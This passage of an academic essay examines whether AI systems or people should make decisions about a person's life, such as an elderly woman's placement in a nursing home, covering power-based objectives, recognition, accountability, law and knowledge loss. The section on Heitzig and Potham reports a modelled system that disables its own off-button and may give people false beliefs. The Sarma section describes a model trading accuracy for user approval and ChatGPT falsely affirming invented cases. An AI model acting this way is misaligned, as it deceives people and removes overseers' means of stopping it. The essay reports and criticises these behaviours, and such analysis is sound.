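where the sum covers all the possible goals. The parameter ζ is greater than 1, so that one reliable prospect counts for more than several doubtful ones, and Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2.

Suppose the only goals are living in each of the three homes, and delay doesn't matter. If the woman can have whichever home she wants, her power is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the official places her, she can achieve only one goal, so her power is log₂ 1, which is 0, however much she likes the home. The measure therefore captures a loss that Frankfurt's test misses. It also handles adaptive preferences well. Because it counts goals she might have had, she does not gain power by ceasing to want what she cannot get.

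But this measure only counts options, and Raz's example of the man in the pit shows that it also matters what the options are. If the designers treated ten nearly identical rooms in the nursing home as ten separate goals, a choice among them would be worth 3.3 bits, twice as much as a choice among three different ways of living.

People would not always want more power, either. Heitzig and Potham show that the system would avoid overwhelming people, and would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options to someone who makes mistakes, where β measures how reliably she chooses. If β and ζ are both 2, she would get about six options. In their model of error, she would then pick the one she wanted about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent if there were only three. A woman deciding where to spend the rest of her life might well prefer three options.

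Larger problems arise when the system adds up the power of different people. Heitzig and Potham use the formula P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), which gives most weight to those with the least power. They prove that gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 people who start with 1 bit can never offset the loss of another person's last choice, which reduces her from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 3, this protects her against any gain to seven others, but not to eight. If each of the eight goes from two achievable goals to five, the sum inside the formula falls from 1.125 to 1.064, so total power rises, and a system that maximises it would favour taking away her choice. A higher ξ raises the number of people needed but never removes the possibility. Heitzig and Potham connect this feature with minimal individual rights, but a right that depends on how many others would gain from violating it is weaker than what most people mean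 by a right.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other incentives. The system would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and would make binding promises so that people could plan around it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more. In one model, it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people who depend on its help would permanently lose power. Giving people false beliefs is a form of manipulation, and disabling the button leaves them no way back, two of the things that turn delegation into a loss of autonomy. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for spreading false beliefs and call for independent attempts to find faults. Their evidence so far consists of proofs and reasoning about simple models, and they leave tests at scale to later work.

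They also mention using power as a constraint, so that a system could pursue another aim as long as people's long-term power did not fall. They note that this may be impossible to satisfy. If the woman's health is failing, her power will decline whatever anyone does. And a constraint on people's total power would still allow the system to take power from her and give it to others.

A constraint on who decides, such as "Do not move her without her agreement", works differently. It restricts what the official does, and he can usually comply by leaving her where she is. It needs exceptions for emergencies and a rule about who speaks for her if she is unconscious or can no longer understand the choice. But it does not require anyone to measure her autonomy, and it lets her make choices that leave her with fewer options, such as selling her house, committing to one way of living, or telling the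 program to choose. A system designed to maximise her future power might delay each of these.

The measure could still be useful for decisions that no single person has the right to make. A council might use it to compare building more sheltered flats with paying for more home visits, since either would change what many residents could choose. But the council would need the woman's agreement before moving her into one of the flats.

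## The case for having a person decide

If the woman can no longer understand the choice between the three homes, the council cannot ask for her agreement, and someone else has to decide for her. Suppose the council's program picks the home that any experienced social worker would have picked. Some people would still object that a social worker should have decided. They have to explain what was wrong with letting the program decide, since the woman would have gone to the same home either way.

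In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, including the work of judges, whether or not computers can do them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because a computer's ability to do a judge's work would not show that it should. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automatic therapy.

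Weizenbaum also made a weaker claim, that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. A wise computer would answer that objection, but it would not refute his stronger claim that some tasks are unsuitable for any computer. Anyone who defends the stronger claim has to explain what a person contributes to a decision besides the right answer.

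### Recognition and moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks that a person contributes recognition respect. This is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone facing a decision that could change her life deserves recognition respect from whoever makes it.
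2. To show this respect, the decision-maker must bear the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it for this particular person while understanding what it will do to her life.
3. AI systems cannot bear that weight.
4. So an AI system that makes such a decision denies the person recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka applies the argument to relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. A doctor who merely reads out a program's verdict that treatment should stop has left part of her job undone, even if the program has made no mistake and the patient could hold her to account. The argument therefore differs from the usual complaint that nobody is to blame when a machine makes a mistake.

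The second premise is persuasive for decisions made at a patient's bedside, but it also counts against many decisions that people make. A judge who sentences dozens of people in a morning bears little of the weight of each sentence, and an insurance clerk who signs refusals without reading them bears none. Susienka can accept this, but then her argument supports making decisions attentively, and replacing a program with an overworked official would not achieve that.

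Susienka's argument also leaves more room for machines than it first appears to. She objects to people reporting an AI system's conclusion without endorsing it as their own. A doctor who studies a program's recommendation, thinks about what it would mean for her patient and then adopts it seems to bear the moral weight of the decision. Susienka doubts that this would happen often. She expects people with the power to overrule a program to feel pressure to agree with it, and she questions whether their signature is enough to protect anyone's dignity. Studies of human oversight can test her prediction about how people behave.

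Giving people recognition may also mean making more mistakes. Suppose a program would place 5 people in every 100 in an unsuitable home, while careful social workers would misplace 8. Relying on the social workers would give all 100 recognition, but 3 more would live somewhere unsuitable. Susienka does not say how many extra mistakes would be acceptable for the sake of recognition. She accepts that a society might reasonably choose the machine in some cases, and that someone from a group that the courts have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. Other considerations can therefore outweigh her "right to a human decision", and she wants the public to settle where it applies through deliberation.

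Susienka's second argument concerns the people who hand decisions over. The American philosopher John Dewey thought democracy depends on citizens having a sense of "effective responsibility", which they lose when they feel their contribution makes no difference. Susienka fears that automation would have this effect. She also cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a long mandatory sentence on a teenager standing in front of her may start to doubt the law and say so, whereas a program would simply apply it. This is a good reason to keep people involved in applying harsh or untested laws, but Susienka offers no evidence of how much automation would weaken citizens' sense of responsibility.

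### Answering for a decision

A related argument is based on responsibility. Whoever makes a grave decision about another person must be able to answer for it by explaining it, accepting blame and correcting mistakes. A machine can do none of this in the relevant sense, so a person must decide.

Accountability does not strictly require a person to make each decision. A manufacturer answers for a lift that traps someone, even though nobody at the company decided to trap them. A council could likewise answer for its program by correcting errors and compensating the people they harm. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that because AI systems can bear no responsibility, all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them.

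Adding a person can even make responsibility harder to trace. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's warning about "moral crumple zones", people whose main function is to absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. The council could discipline an official who signs whatever its program recommends, but he could not give his reasons for choosing the nursing home, because he only signed the recommendation.

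The argument therefore supports a human decision only when answering for the decision includes explaining how the decision-maker weighed the person's circumstances. It is reasonable to expect this explanation from a judge who sends someone to prison. It is less obvious that a parking fine requires one, since a named official who answers for the whole system may be enough.

### Judgement by someone who could be judged

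Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two legal scholars, wanted a defence of human judgement that would not depend on machines being worse at it. Many people say that human intuition catches errors that machines miss. In a draft abstract reproduced in the blog post *Brennan-Marquez & Henderson on AI Decisionmakers* (2018), they call this plausible for now but expect it to "wear thin" as technology improves. Their own defence is what they call role-reversibility:

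1. In a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgement of the same kind.
2. An AI judge can never be a defendant.
3. So an AI judge violates democratic equality, however accurate it is.

The main example in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) is the criminal jury. A juror can look at the defendant and think that, with worse luck, she might be in his place. Citizens who judge one another in this way are governing themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson consider this among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they do not claim that juries arose for this reason. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots are also defendants.

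Human judges often fail the role-reversibility test too. A judge who hears asylum claims in her own country cannot become an asylum seeker there. A thirty-year-old official who chooses a nursing home for someone comes closer to passing, because he will probably be old one day and may depend on another official. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises a different objection, which is that role-reversibility serves further ends that AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if the purpose is to stop people from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, it might be enough that the legislators who write an AI court's rules can also appear before it.

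Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible in principle to automate. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, had argued that mercy is a poor foundation for a right, because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to have his petition read by someone who can pardon him. That right to ask a person for leniency after the decision would be compatible with letting a machine make the decision.

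### One's own case

Susienka also objects that programs judge people by their postcode or their parents' behaviour. She thinks she deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report on people who resemble her in a few respects. Her further claim that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability is too strong. A patient who learns that nine in ten people with her condition survive an operation has learned something useful about her own prospects. People also generalise, as a social worker does when relying on what happened to earlier clients, and Huq points out that a program could take account of individual evidence while an official relied on statistics.

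Huq finds a narrower version of the objection more convincing. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is probably blue now. A friend walks past the laptop, and the screen looks blue to him. If it turns out not to have been blue, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, such as colour blindness. Had the screen been a different colour, the friend would normally have believed something different, but the owner would not.

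This difference matters when a court assigns blame for a past act. If courts convicted people because most people like them were guilty, staying innocent would protect nobody, and the threat of punishment would no longer deter. Huq thinks the objection does not apply to predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend if released on bail. Governments already rely on statistics about whole populations when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and he sees no reason to rule out using them for individual predictions.

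Bail is a harder case than seat belts. A man detained because of a forecast loses his liberty just as a convicted man does, and if the forecast depends on things he cannot change, good behaviour will not help him. But his objection is to the evidence, and replacing the program with a human judge who used the same forecast would not answer it.

### The better-decision argument

Many of these objections lead to the same reply, which its critics and supporters call the better-decision argument:

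1. The reasons for wanting a person to decide are really reasons for wanting decisions with certain qualities, such as accuracy, fairness and respect.
2. A machine's decisions can have these qualities, sometimes to a greater degree than a person's.
3. So people have a claim to the best available decision, whoever or whatever makes it.

Huq's article is a main source of this argument, although Susienka lists him among the advocates of a right to a human decision. Huq examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds none that justifies it in general. His alternative is a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises as a right to better decisions, by humans or machines. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He leaves the details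 of how it should protect privacy, equality and due process to other work.

Huq starts by observing that people are involved in every machine decision, because they choose its data and its goal. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person looks at the case after the machine has classified someone. He tests this idea on the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

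Letting people in Taylor's position appeal to a person seems clearly right, but Huq argues that others will appeal too, including people whom the program refused correctly, and that whether someone appeals may depend more on wealth and education than on the strength of the case. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and all 1,000 appeal. A reviewer grants 80 of the 100 deserving appeals and rejects 810 of the 900 undeserving ones. This leaves 20 wrongful refusals and adds 90 wrongful grants, so errors rise from 100 to 110 even though she decides most appeals of both kinds correctly.

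Whether this makes things worse depends on how bad each error is. If refusing an eligible person is twice as bad as housing an ineligible one, the harm falls from 200 to 130. Huq would answer that an ineligible tenant may take a home from someone who needs it, in which case the two errors may be equally bad. These hypothetical figures show that even a fairly accurate reviewer can increase the number of errors, and that judging the result requires a value judgement.

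Huq would prefer officials to audit the whole system and correct its data, which would also help people who never appeal. That is sensible, but an audit may come too late for someone who needs a home now. A council can audit the system and still hear individual appeals. Huq accepts that individual complaints may help reveal faults in a system.

He also disputes the assumption that human decisions are more dignified. An applicant for welfare may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who has only a few minutes for her and may dislike her. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that some users find easier to talk to because they do not feel judged. He calls such examples suggestive, not conclusive. They show that a machine can spare people humiliation, but Susienka is asking for recognition, which a ticket machine, for example, does not give.

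The argument that algorithms should decide because they decide better is strongest when nobody's standing is at issue. According to Huq, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective program that located defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer. Choosing where to dig did not require recognising anyone's standing, and residents most needed the defective pipes to be found.

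Its weak point is the first premise, which assumes that who makes a decision does not in itself affect how good the decision is. Sometimes it clearly matters who does something. An apology from the person who caused an injury is worth more than a better-written one from a stranger. If Susienka or Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right, a human decision is better in one respect, and that has to be weighed against any accuracy gained by using a machine. Solove and Matsumi (2023) object in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that people who favour machines because human judgement is flawed overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people.

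Huq thinks that machines are suited to making large numbers of similar predictions from plentiful data, as in welfare and bail, and are currently unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, which include many of the questions that courts settle at trial. He and Susienka may therefore agree that a person should decide how much punishment someone deserves. But predictions also involve ethical choices, such as where to set the cut-off for high risk.

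### When nobody is sure what is better

Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that both sides have neglected normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. A self-driving car with perfect sensors might predict exactly whom it would hit if it turned and whom it would hit if it did not. Its engineers could still be unsure whether it should turn, and more data about the crash would not resolve their uncertainty.

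Cox first uses this point against people who favour human judges because they can explain themselves. These people want an explanation that matches the judge's actual reasons, but Cox argues that a judge who responds rationally to normative uncertainty will not generally provide one. Suppose a judge is choosing between a long and a short sentence and is unsure whether punishment should aim at desert or at rehabilitation. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that desert is the right aim. If it is, the long sentence is worth 10 and the short one 9. If rehabilitation is the right aim, the long sentence is worth 0 and the short one 10. The short sentence has an expected value of 9.4 and the long one 6, so she chooses the short one, even though she thinks desert, which supports the long one, is more likely to be the right aim. If her written opinion then defends the short sentence by appealing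 to rehabilitation, it gives a respectable justification but not her actual reasoning.

The judge could publish her doubts instead, and her explanation would then match her reasons. Cox's argument therefore concerns what judges generally do and does not show that they cannot explain themselves. It does show that the usual judicial opinion is a doubtful standard for machines.

Cox then uses this point to challenge the better-decision argument, which assumes that somebody knows what "better" means. Engineers who are unsure what it means usually pick one objective and build it in. Cox argues that this ignores what is at stake if they pick the wrong one. In the example, a program built to maximise desert would impose the long sentence to gain one point under that theory, at the risk of losing ten under the other.

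She also argues that a program given only one objective can select a dominated option. If the long and short sentences were both worth 10 for desert, a program that maximised only desert would rank them equally. It might then select the long one, although the short one is far better for rehabilitation.

This is a strong objection to programs with one fixed objective, but engineers can build other kinds. Eckersley proposes objectives that contain uncertainty, which would let a program take several views into account, as the judge does. Somebody would still have to decide how likely each view is to be true and how to compare a point of desert with a point of rehabilitation, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. The judge faces the same difficulty, but she can reconsider the theories when a case troubles her.

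### Whether AI could be the right kind of agent

The recognition argument depends on the premise that AI systems cannot bear moral weight. Susienka grants that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, so they may be rudimentary agents. But she thinks they lack self-consciousness, emotions, a body like ours and the shared vulnerability from which compassion can grow. She sees no reason to assume that more autonomous systems will become capable of reflection and recognition.

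She adds that even a machine that could bear moral weight would lack the obligations that people owe one another through their relationships. This is less convincing, because a new judge has no relationship with a defendant before the trial, and her duties to him come with her appointment. If a machine could have duties at all, it is unclear why an appointment could not create them.

Sarma makes the more ambitious claim that no system consisting entirely of optimisation can be governed by norms. On this account, a genuine agent must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere makes up for crossing them, and must have an alarm that stops it when it is about to cross one. Sarma argues that the alarm cannot be another calculation, because faulty calculations cannot be relied on to detect their own faults. A second calculation could monitor the first, but it would need a third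 to monitor it, and so on.

In Sarma's example, the single reward score used to train a language model gives 100 points for factual accuracy and 10 for pleasing the user. A model trained this way will give up accuracy once doing so earns 101 points for user satisfaction, so the score does not make accuracy a fixed requirement. Sarma sees the same fault in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were.

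Sarma answers the objection that people optimise too by arguing that optimisation does not determine everything they do. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced people whose habits and capacities work by their own logic, and who do not calculate how to have the most descendants. People also pursue money and status, but an executive maximising profit can still stop when the next step would be wrong.

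But the same reply applies to language models. Developers maximise a reward during training, much as evolution selected for reproduction. The finished model computes its next word from fixed internal settings, without using the reward. If selection could produce creatures that refuse to trade certain things away, Sarma's argument does not show that training could never produce models that refuse too. Invented court cases are evidence that ChatGPT lacked a reliable commitment to the truth in 2023, but they do not prove that every system developers could train would lack one.

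Two other steps are doubtful. Sarma maintains that ranking aims in strict order only hides the rate at which one is traded for another. But a strict order has no such rate, because no gain in the lower aim can make up for even the smallest loss in the higher one. The care program, for example, put safety first and used independence only to break ties. Sarma also contrasts a pilot, who stops trusting instruments that contradict each other, with an autopilot that carries on. Real autopilots can disconnect when their sensors disagree, as the one on Air France flight 447 did in 2009. Sarma would reply that engineers imposed this rule from outside and that it cannot cover situations they did not foresee. That is a fair point about simple rules, but the difference between pilot and autopilot is then one of flexibility, which may be a matter of degree.

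Sarma also holds that observers can sometimes show that a system lacks the alarm but can never prove that it has one. The test would then be of little help in choosing between a program and an official, since nobody could confirm that the official passes it. Sarma leaves open whether engineers could build another kind of machine that would qualify.

### What more capable AI would change

Several of the objections apply to today's machines. Critics complain that programs judge people by crude categories, which better data could fix. A machine that could weigh rival views about what it ought to do would overcome Cox's objection to fixed objectives, and might also make some of the ethical decisions that Huq now reserves for people. Weizenbaum's warning against giving computers tasks that demand wisdom would no longer apply if a machine were wise.

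The recognition argument would hold however accurate machines became, but it would fail if a machine understood what a decision meant to someone and cared about it. It would be hard to know when that had happened, and Susienka worries that people who have become attached to chatbots may wrongly believe it has.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue for role-reversibility, the principle that whoever judges others should also be able to stand trial. They intend the argument to hold even if machines are superior in every practical sense. It would still apply to a caring machine that no court could try, and would lapse only if machines became members of the community who could be defendants as well as judges.

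Dewey's point about effective responsibility is the most durable, because it concerns what happens to citizens who stop deciding, however good the machine's decisions are. But it does not identify which decisions citizens need to keep. A council that let a program allocate nursing home places might use the time saved to debate how much to spend on care, and its members could feel more responsible for the result.

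### What the law requires of the human

The best-known legal rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

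Because of the word "solely", whether Article 22 applies depends on what the human does. Huq reports that official guidelines place a decision outside Article 22 if a person reviews the machine's output and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. He objects that the regulation does not define a meaningful review, which could mean reconsidering the whole case or only checking that the system followed the correct procedure.

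In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed one gap in the rules on automated decisions, in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So a bank employee who nearly always follows the score does not make the refusal a human decision.

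Some American courts have taken a similar approach. Huq notes that Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in Eric Loomis's case in 2016 that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. A judge may use the score but must have other grounds for the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires developers of high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits and the courts, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Apart from a rule that two people must verify certain biometric identifications, Article 14 does not require a person to make or approve each decision. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review,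 July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone means that a person must be involved in dismissals. As with Article 22, how well this protects workers depends on how much that person has to find out and consider before accepting the AI's recommendation.

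Organisations have a strong incentive to keep human review short. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it, and the agency would investigate any disagreement. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee with five minutes might catch an obvious error, but could hardly bear the moral weight of the decision in Susienka's sense. Sarma predicts that people who check AI output under such quotas will end up looking only for the expected format and features.

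In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the purposes the Article 22 right might serve, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to promote human agency by other means as well as, or instead of, placing a person in the process. For a woman who can no longer speak for herself, one such means might be an advocate who knew her before she became ill and has the time and legal power to challenge where the council puts her.

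## Knowledge that people gain by making decisions themselves

An advocate who knew the woman before she became ill can tell the council things that are not in its files, such as which neighbour she avoids and what calms her at night. The advocate learned these things by spending time with her and making small decisions on her behalf. People gain this kind of knowledge by making decisions, and they may stop gaining it if they let a program decide instead. They then have less to go on if they want to challenge the program's choice or make the choice themselves again.

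### Knowledge missing from the records

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the grounds that no planner could collect the necessary knowledge. If somebody had all the facts and knew everyone's preferences, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. But much of what matters is knowledge of particular circumstances, which is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half-empty, and a manager knows that one of his machines is idle. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might be the best judge of scientific knowledge, but thought that such knowledge was only a small part of what an economy needs.

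Statistics cannot replace this knowledge, in his view, because anyone who compiles them has to treat different things as the same. Circumstances also change faster than reports can reach the centre. People can often use what they know only if they make the decision themselves or actively cooperate with whoever does.

Hayek's solution is the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses tin decides how much to cut back. One manufacturer switches to another metal, while another pays the higher price because no other metal will work. Neither has to explain his decision to a planner, and each may not have known how much he needed tin until he saw the new price. Some of the knowledge a planner would want therefore appears only when people choose.

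An optimiser that learns from records of people's choices loses that source of data once it chooses for them. If a council's program learns from past placements and then places everyone, later records will contain the program's choices instead of the residents'. The program could become very good at predicting where people will end up without learning anything about where they would have chosen to go.

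Hayek's argument is about using knowledge efficiently, so it supports leaving a decision with whoever knows the circumstances best, and that might be a carer rather than the woman herself. Prices are also a poor guide to the wishes of people with little money. If the woman cannot afford home visits, their price will not reflect how much she wants them.

The political scientist James Scott studied what happens when planners impose a simplified scheme on a complicated place. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells his best-known case, scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared away the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the undergrowth had sheltered animals and enriched the soil. The damage became visible only after several generations.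 The new forests were more vulnerable to storms and disease, and the foresters eventually had to bring in fertilisers and insecticides and reintroduce birds and insects.

The foresters' objective was incomplete, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but Scott was also concerned with knowledge. He used the Greek word *mētis* for practical skill that people acquire through long experience of a particular place and cannot fully write down. He argued that planners who override it often ruin their own schemes. An optimiser trained on the first generation's timber yields would have recommended planting more of the same. Someone who had worked in the old forest might have noticed the poorer soil sooner, but the foresters would have had to ask. One forest does not show that central schemes generally fail, and vaccination programmes save lives even though they ignore most local detail.

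Even a complete record of behaviour can mislead. Schmer-Galunder describes the Balinese cockfights studied by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, at which men bet large sums at even odds on birds that were visibly outmatched. According to Geertz, the men knew they were betting to show loyalty to their allies and save face. A program with a record of every bet might infer instead that they were bad at judging birds.

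Modern AI weakens part of Hayek's argument. A language model can read every carer's notes, or talk to each resident for an hour and store the details, which no committee has time to do. It therefore does not have to lump people together as a statistician does. If the woman mentions her friends, the model can take them into account. It may well gather dispersed knowledge better than the officials it replaces.

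An AI system still depends on what people are willing and able to tell it. A woman who is afraid of losing her home may not mention that she fell last week, and she cannot report a preference she has not yet formed. Hayek adds that the person on the spot also needs information from elsewhere. AI is well suited to providing this, for example by telling the woman's daughter which flats will soon be vacant. His argument therefore fits well with AI that informs local decision-makers and counts mainly against AI that replaces them.

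### Learning what one values

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) draws on practical induction, the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people learn what to value. Someone adopts a goal, lives with it for a while, notices whether life becomes more absorbing or more tedious, and then keeps the goal, changes it or gives it up. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He started looking for elegant climbs instead and trying to move with as much control as he could, and he came home from climbing trips rested and happy.

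The woman could learn about her values in a similar way by spending a month in the sheltered flat. She might discover that she hardly misses her garden but cannot bear eating at fixed times. A questionnaire completed beforehand could not have recorded this, because she would not have known it yet.

However, she would learn much the same from a month in the flat if a program had chosen it for her. She needs to live with the result and be able to act on what she learns. Practical induction is therefore a better argument for letting people revise decisions than for always letting them make the first choice. It is also of little help with decisions people can make only once, such as giving up a tenancy.

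Nguyen mainly worries that people may stop adjusting their values. Value capture happens when someone with rich, subtle or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of them, which comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their life. His main example is the Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps.

Suppose a man who spends too long at his laptop wants to feel at ease in his body. That is hard to aim for from day to day, so he buys a Fitbit and sets a daily step target. After a few months, he considers whether he feels better, and he is prepared to change the target if he doesn't. Nguyen does not call this value capture, because the man is still using the step count to serve his own idea of health.

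Then he stops asking and judges a day healthy if he has reached his target. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the man would still describe his concern for health as he always did, but the metric now determines how he applies that value. Eventually he may forget why he bought the device and keep walking when his knees hurt. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who would not go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when they had missed their targets. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps were more important than art or friendship.

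A metric can also prevent people from forming their own values. Nguyen cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking law schools, applicants had to compare schools with different missions, such as academic research or serving the local community. This made many applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

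People often agree to this kind of influence, for example by buying a Fitbit for motivation, and Nguyen accepts that the trade-off is sometimes worthwhile. He once explained the harm as a violation of autonomy, but dropped that explanation after reading the literature on relational autonomy, and he is undecided about whether a better version is possible. He now argues that institutions design metrics that are easy to count and compare across many people, so the metrics are unlikely to suit any particular person.

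That argument is weaker against a program that learns each person's values separately. If the woman told it every week how she was finding the flat, it could revise its estimate of her values much as she would herself. But she would still have to notice how she felt and be willing to say so. If the program instead showed her a weekly independence score, she might refuse help with her shoes to keep the score up, even though she would rather save her energy for the garden.

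### Practice in moral judgement

Aristotle held that people become good at moral judgement by practising it. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman think that AI threatens this practice. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The distinctive function of human beings is to reason well, and an important part of this is practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation.
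2. People develop virtues by exercising their reason over a long period.
3. Having these virtues and acting on them is part of living well.
4. AI is taking over decisions that exercise practical wisdom, such as whom to hire and who should get a loan.
5. So AI deprives people of an activity through which they become and remain good.

Tsai and Ku find the argument convincing and think a practically wise person must know why she succeeds in living well. By that standard, someone who follows excellent advice without understanding it is not practically wise, even if her life goes well.

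The worry that people will lose skills by leaving decisions to AI depends only on the claim that judgement improves with practice, not on the idea that human beings have a function, which many philosophers doubt. Practice improves judgement only if people find out how their decisions turned out. A loan officer who refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid the money, so he could go on refusing the wrong people for decades. Most people get their moral practice from dealing with family, friends and colleagues, not from deciding on loans, so the worry would apply to many more people if they also let AI settle their family quarrels.

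Yang replies that artificial advisers could help people develop practical wisdom. He imagines artificial moral agents that choose their own ethical standards and act on them in unfamiliar situations. On Aristotle's account, someone is responsible for an action only if she controls it and knows what she is doing. Yang thinks an advanced machine could meet the first condition but not the second, because recognising what matters morally partly depends on feelings such as pity and shame. Since the machine could not be responsible for its actions, people could not hand their moral judgement over to it and would have to keep deliberating. It could help them by pointing out conflicts between values, indicating uncertainty and suggesting alternatives. For example, if officials told it to cut carbon emissions immediately, it might recommend investing in clean-energy research instead.

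This shows at most that people should not defer to such a machine. Yang also needs to show that they won't, and he relies on their responsibility to keep them engaged. But people can be responsible for a decision and still lack the time to think about it. The referees in Nevada's plan, for example, would sign each ruling after only about five minutes.

How much practice people get therefore depends heavily on the adviser's design. If a program asks a social worker where she would place someone and then challenges her reasons, she gets more practice than she would alone. If it opens with a recommendation and an "approve" button, she gets very little. Similarly, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) reports emerging evidence from education that generative AI can support students' development when its designers build in suitable guidance, and can harm learning when they do not.

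### A model of collective knowledge loss

People who learn less may also contribute less to what everyone knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, a person needs both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of the particular case to make a good decision. A doctor, for example, has to understand both the disease and the patient.

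The model has four main assumptions:

- Knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge.
- Anyone who studies her own case also adds a little to general knowledge, but her contribution is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.
- AI gives advice about individual cases and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date.

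Let V be the community's uncertainty about general matters (technically, the variance of its estimate). Let E be the information that everyone's effort adds in one period, and D the uncertainty added by changes in the world. Uncertainty in the next period is then

1/(1/V + E) + D.

Suppose V is 1, E is 1 and D is 0.5. People's effort reduces uncertainty from 1 to 0.5, and changes in the world raise it back to 1, so general knowledge stays the same. If AI advice is so good that people put in only half as much effort, uncertainty rises to 1.17 in the next period and eventually settles at 1.28. If people made no effort at all, it would rise by 0.5 every period without limit.

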